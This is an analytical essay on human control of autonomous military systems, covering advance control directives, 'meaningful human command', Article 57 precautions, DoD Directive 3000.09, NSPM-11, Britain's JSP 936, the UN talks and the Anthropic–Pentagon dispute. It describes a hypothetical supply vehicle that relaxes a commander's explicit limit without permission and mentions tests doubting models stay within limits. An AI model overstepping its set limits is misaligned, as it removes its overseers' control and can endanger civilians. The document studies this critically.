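An *advance control directive* is an explicit contract stating what an autonomous system may do. Devitt proposes it because human attention is poorly matched to machine speed. A cyber defence may act faster than anyone can follow, an undersea drone may do nothing interesting for weeks, and a swarm may do too many things at once. Careful moral reasoning can't be hurried, so she wants people to do it beforehand. Engineers would use simulations to slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until a person could follow each decision. The people responsible would write the contract after learning from these simulations and from exercises, trials and operations.

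The commander must then know how the unit behaves in the situations the directive covers, which is a lot to learn before 2200, but possible. The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because a patient's advance care directive governs what doctors may do to that patient, while a commander's control directive governs what a machine may do to other people, who haven't agreed to anything. Signing the directive can make the commander answerable, but it can't supply those people's consent. Devitt acknowledges that a contract may not explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns. Her chapter doesn't set out the specific legal limits that a real directive would need.

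Hepworth and colleagues took the phrase *meaningful human command* from Devitt but use it differently. In their version, the commander gives the machine an intent, sets limits and delegates the rest, as with a human subordinate. Accountability rests on the training, rules and norms of the whole military unit more than on one person's ability to press a stop button. They say designers should give the machine constraints and preferences like those that shape the commander's own choices, rather than try to predict everything it will do, which they consider impossible in some circumstances.

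Here the commander must know how the machine interprets an intent and must learn its limitations, mainly through realistic training with it. But that training could mislead. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers may come to think of it as a loyal dog, when it follows the sergeant only because a quirk in its scoring makes it favour familiar data.

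In their fictional evacuation, the vehicle met a fallen tree and took the detour without permission, relaxing a limit that the commander had stated outright. That was good initiative in this case, but a commander should fear a machine that relaxes constraints when nobody can reach it if those constraints protect civilians. Meaningful human command would need to separate the limits a machine may relax from those it must never relax. Spreading accountability across a whole unit also invites Sparrow's objection, since everyone may share it without anyone feeling it.

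| Approach | What the commander must know | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | What the unit is doing now, in time to stop a mistake | Fails when the link is cut or events move too fast |
| Advance control directive | How the unit behaves in the cases listed beforehand | Can't cover cases nobody listed |
| Meaningful human command | The unit's limits, and how it interprets an intent | Asks for confidence in choices nobody has predicted |

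A commander can combine these approaches. At the river, people could supervise the scouts until 0100, and a directive could cover the silence afterward. In situations the directive didn't cover, the scouts would follow the commander's intent, within limits that they may never relax.

### The duty of precaution

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Those who use them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions states the last duty most fully. It requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods with a view to minimising harm to civilians. The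 United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

The article sets no minimum percentage for confidence. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a commander with a week to prepare has to do more than one with ten minutes. If a staff officer had the means and time to test how the unit would treat lorries full of refugees, skipping the test would be hard to defend. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and guards this body of law, considers the law harder to obey when a weapon's effects are difficult to predict.

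The scouts are unarmed, but their reports may lead to an attack. If friendly artillery fires on the column, the duty falls on whoever orders the fire. That officer can't treat "fourteen lorries at the crossing" as proof of a military target, because the scouts' task was to count vehicles, and refugees also travel in lorries.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The Pentagon's main policy on the subject is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It aims to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the causes it lists include human error, breakdowns between people and machines, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks.

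The January 2023 version of the directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't say what level is appropriate. According to a DoD ManTech notice, it also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review any non-exempt autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive only sets requirements and doesn't ban any particular weapon. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover the scouts.

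The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive again and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, so a commander needs to check which text is in force. The memorandum calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". That is close to what a test record measures, but the memorandum sets no minimum rate. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which the commander at the river cannot do for two hours.

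Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and doubted that 90 days was enough time for analysis. He also warned that an enemy might use hastily fielded systems to cause an incident that would lead allies to close their bases or airspace to American forces. The memorandum's supporters can point to its demand for rigorous testing. Gallego's concerns and this defense are both compatible with the text, which calls for speed and assurance without ranking them.

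Congress may put some of this into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision to keep human authority over lethal force. The Senate's bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share its safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve, which leaves the same gap as the directive.

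Part of the dispute is over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the current definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the software that links sensors to weapons as itself a weapon system. This matters in the river example, because if a program sent the scouts' reports straight to the guns, with nobody deciding in between, the scouts, the program and the artillery would together select and attack targets, even though the scouts carry no weapons.

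In April the Pentagon approved targeting doctrine that says future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

### Britain's rules and the UN talks

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets the British Ministry of Defence's rules for military AI in general, so unlike the American directive it would apply to unarmed scouts. It puts into practice five principles from 2022, two of which bear directly on the commander. "Understanding" requires the relevant people to have an appropriate grasp of an AI system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways to provide it. "Reliability" requires that systems be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Defence organisations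 must also appoint senior officers responsible for AI. JSP 936 comes closer than the American directive to addressing whether the commander understands the unit, though "appropriate" again leaves the standard to judgement.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The states agreed that a group of government experts should develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). They didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted finished by the end of 2026.

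According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The talks took place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objector can block a new measure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu said a binding instrument was still possible.

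The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Under a ban on unpredictable weapons, a commander who lacked justified confidence in a weapon could not legally use it. The experts would then have to decide how predictable a weapon must be, and to whom, since an engineer with the test data can predict more than an officer at the front.

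### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued publicly about whether current AI models belong in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against the company in February and March. An appeals court has since upheld the company's blacklisting, according to a headline on the defence news site C4ISRNET, but a ruling on whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier does not show whether the supplier's models are fit for such weapons.

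Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's leading AI systems weren't reliable enough to power them, and that supplying them would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research, but that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

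The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that week that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, whose report NDTV carried, that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". Under the presidential memorandum of the same month, no company should be able to disable or withhold an AI system that troops depend on. Otherwise, a contract dispute could stop a commander's scouts from working.

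The two sides disagree less about reliability than the quarrel suggests. None of these Pentagon statements claims that current models are fit to select and attack targets alone. In them, the department says that it isn't using the models that way and that the government, not a supplier, should decide what is lawful. Amodei's claim is about fitness, but his statement gives no failure rate and concerns general-purpose models. A narrow program that shoots down drones over an empty field could be reliable enough even if a language model that interprets orders isn't. The models have also changed since February, though the UK tests in September are a reason not to assume that newer ones are better at staying within their limits.

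A commander can't settle the question from either side's statements, but the supplier's warning affects who answers for a failure. If the supplier had called such a model unreliable for controlling a weapon and an officer used it for that anyway, the officer could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the result. The officer's best defence would be tests of the model on that weapon, in that kind of mission, with a count of the breaches.
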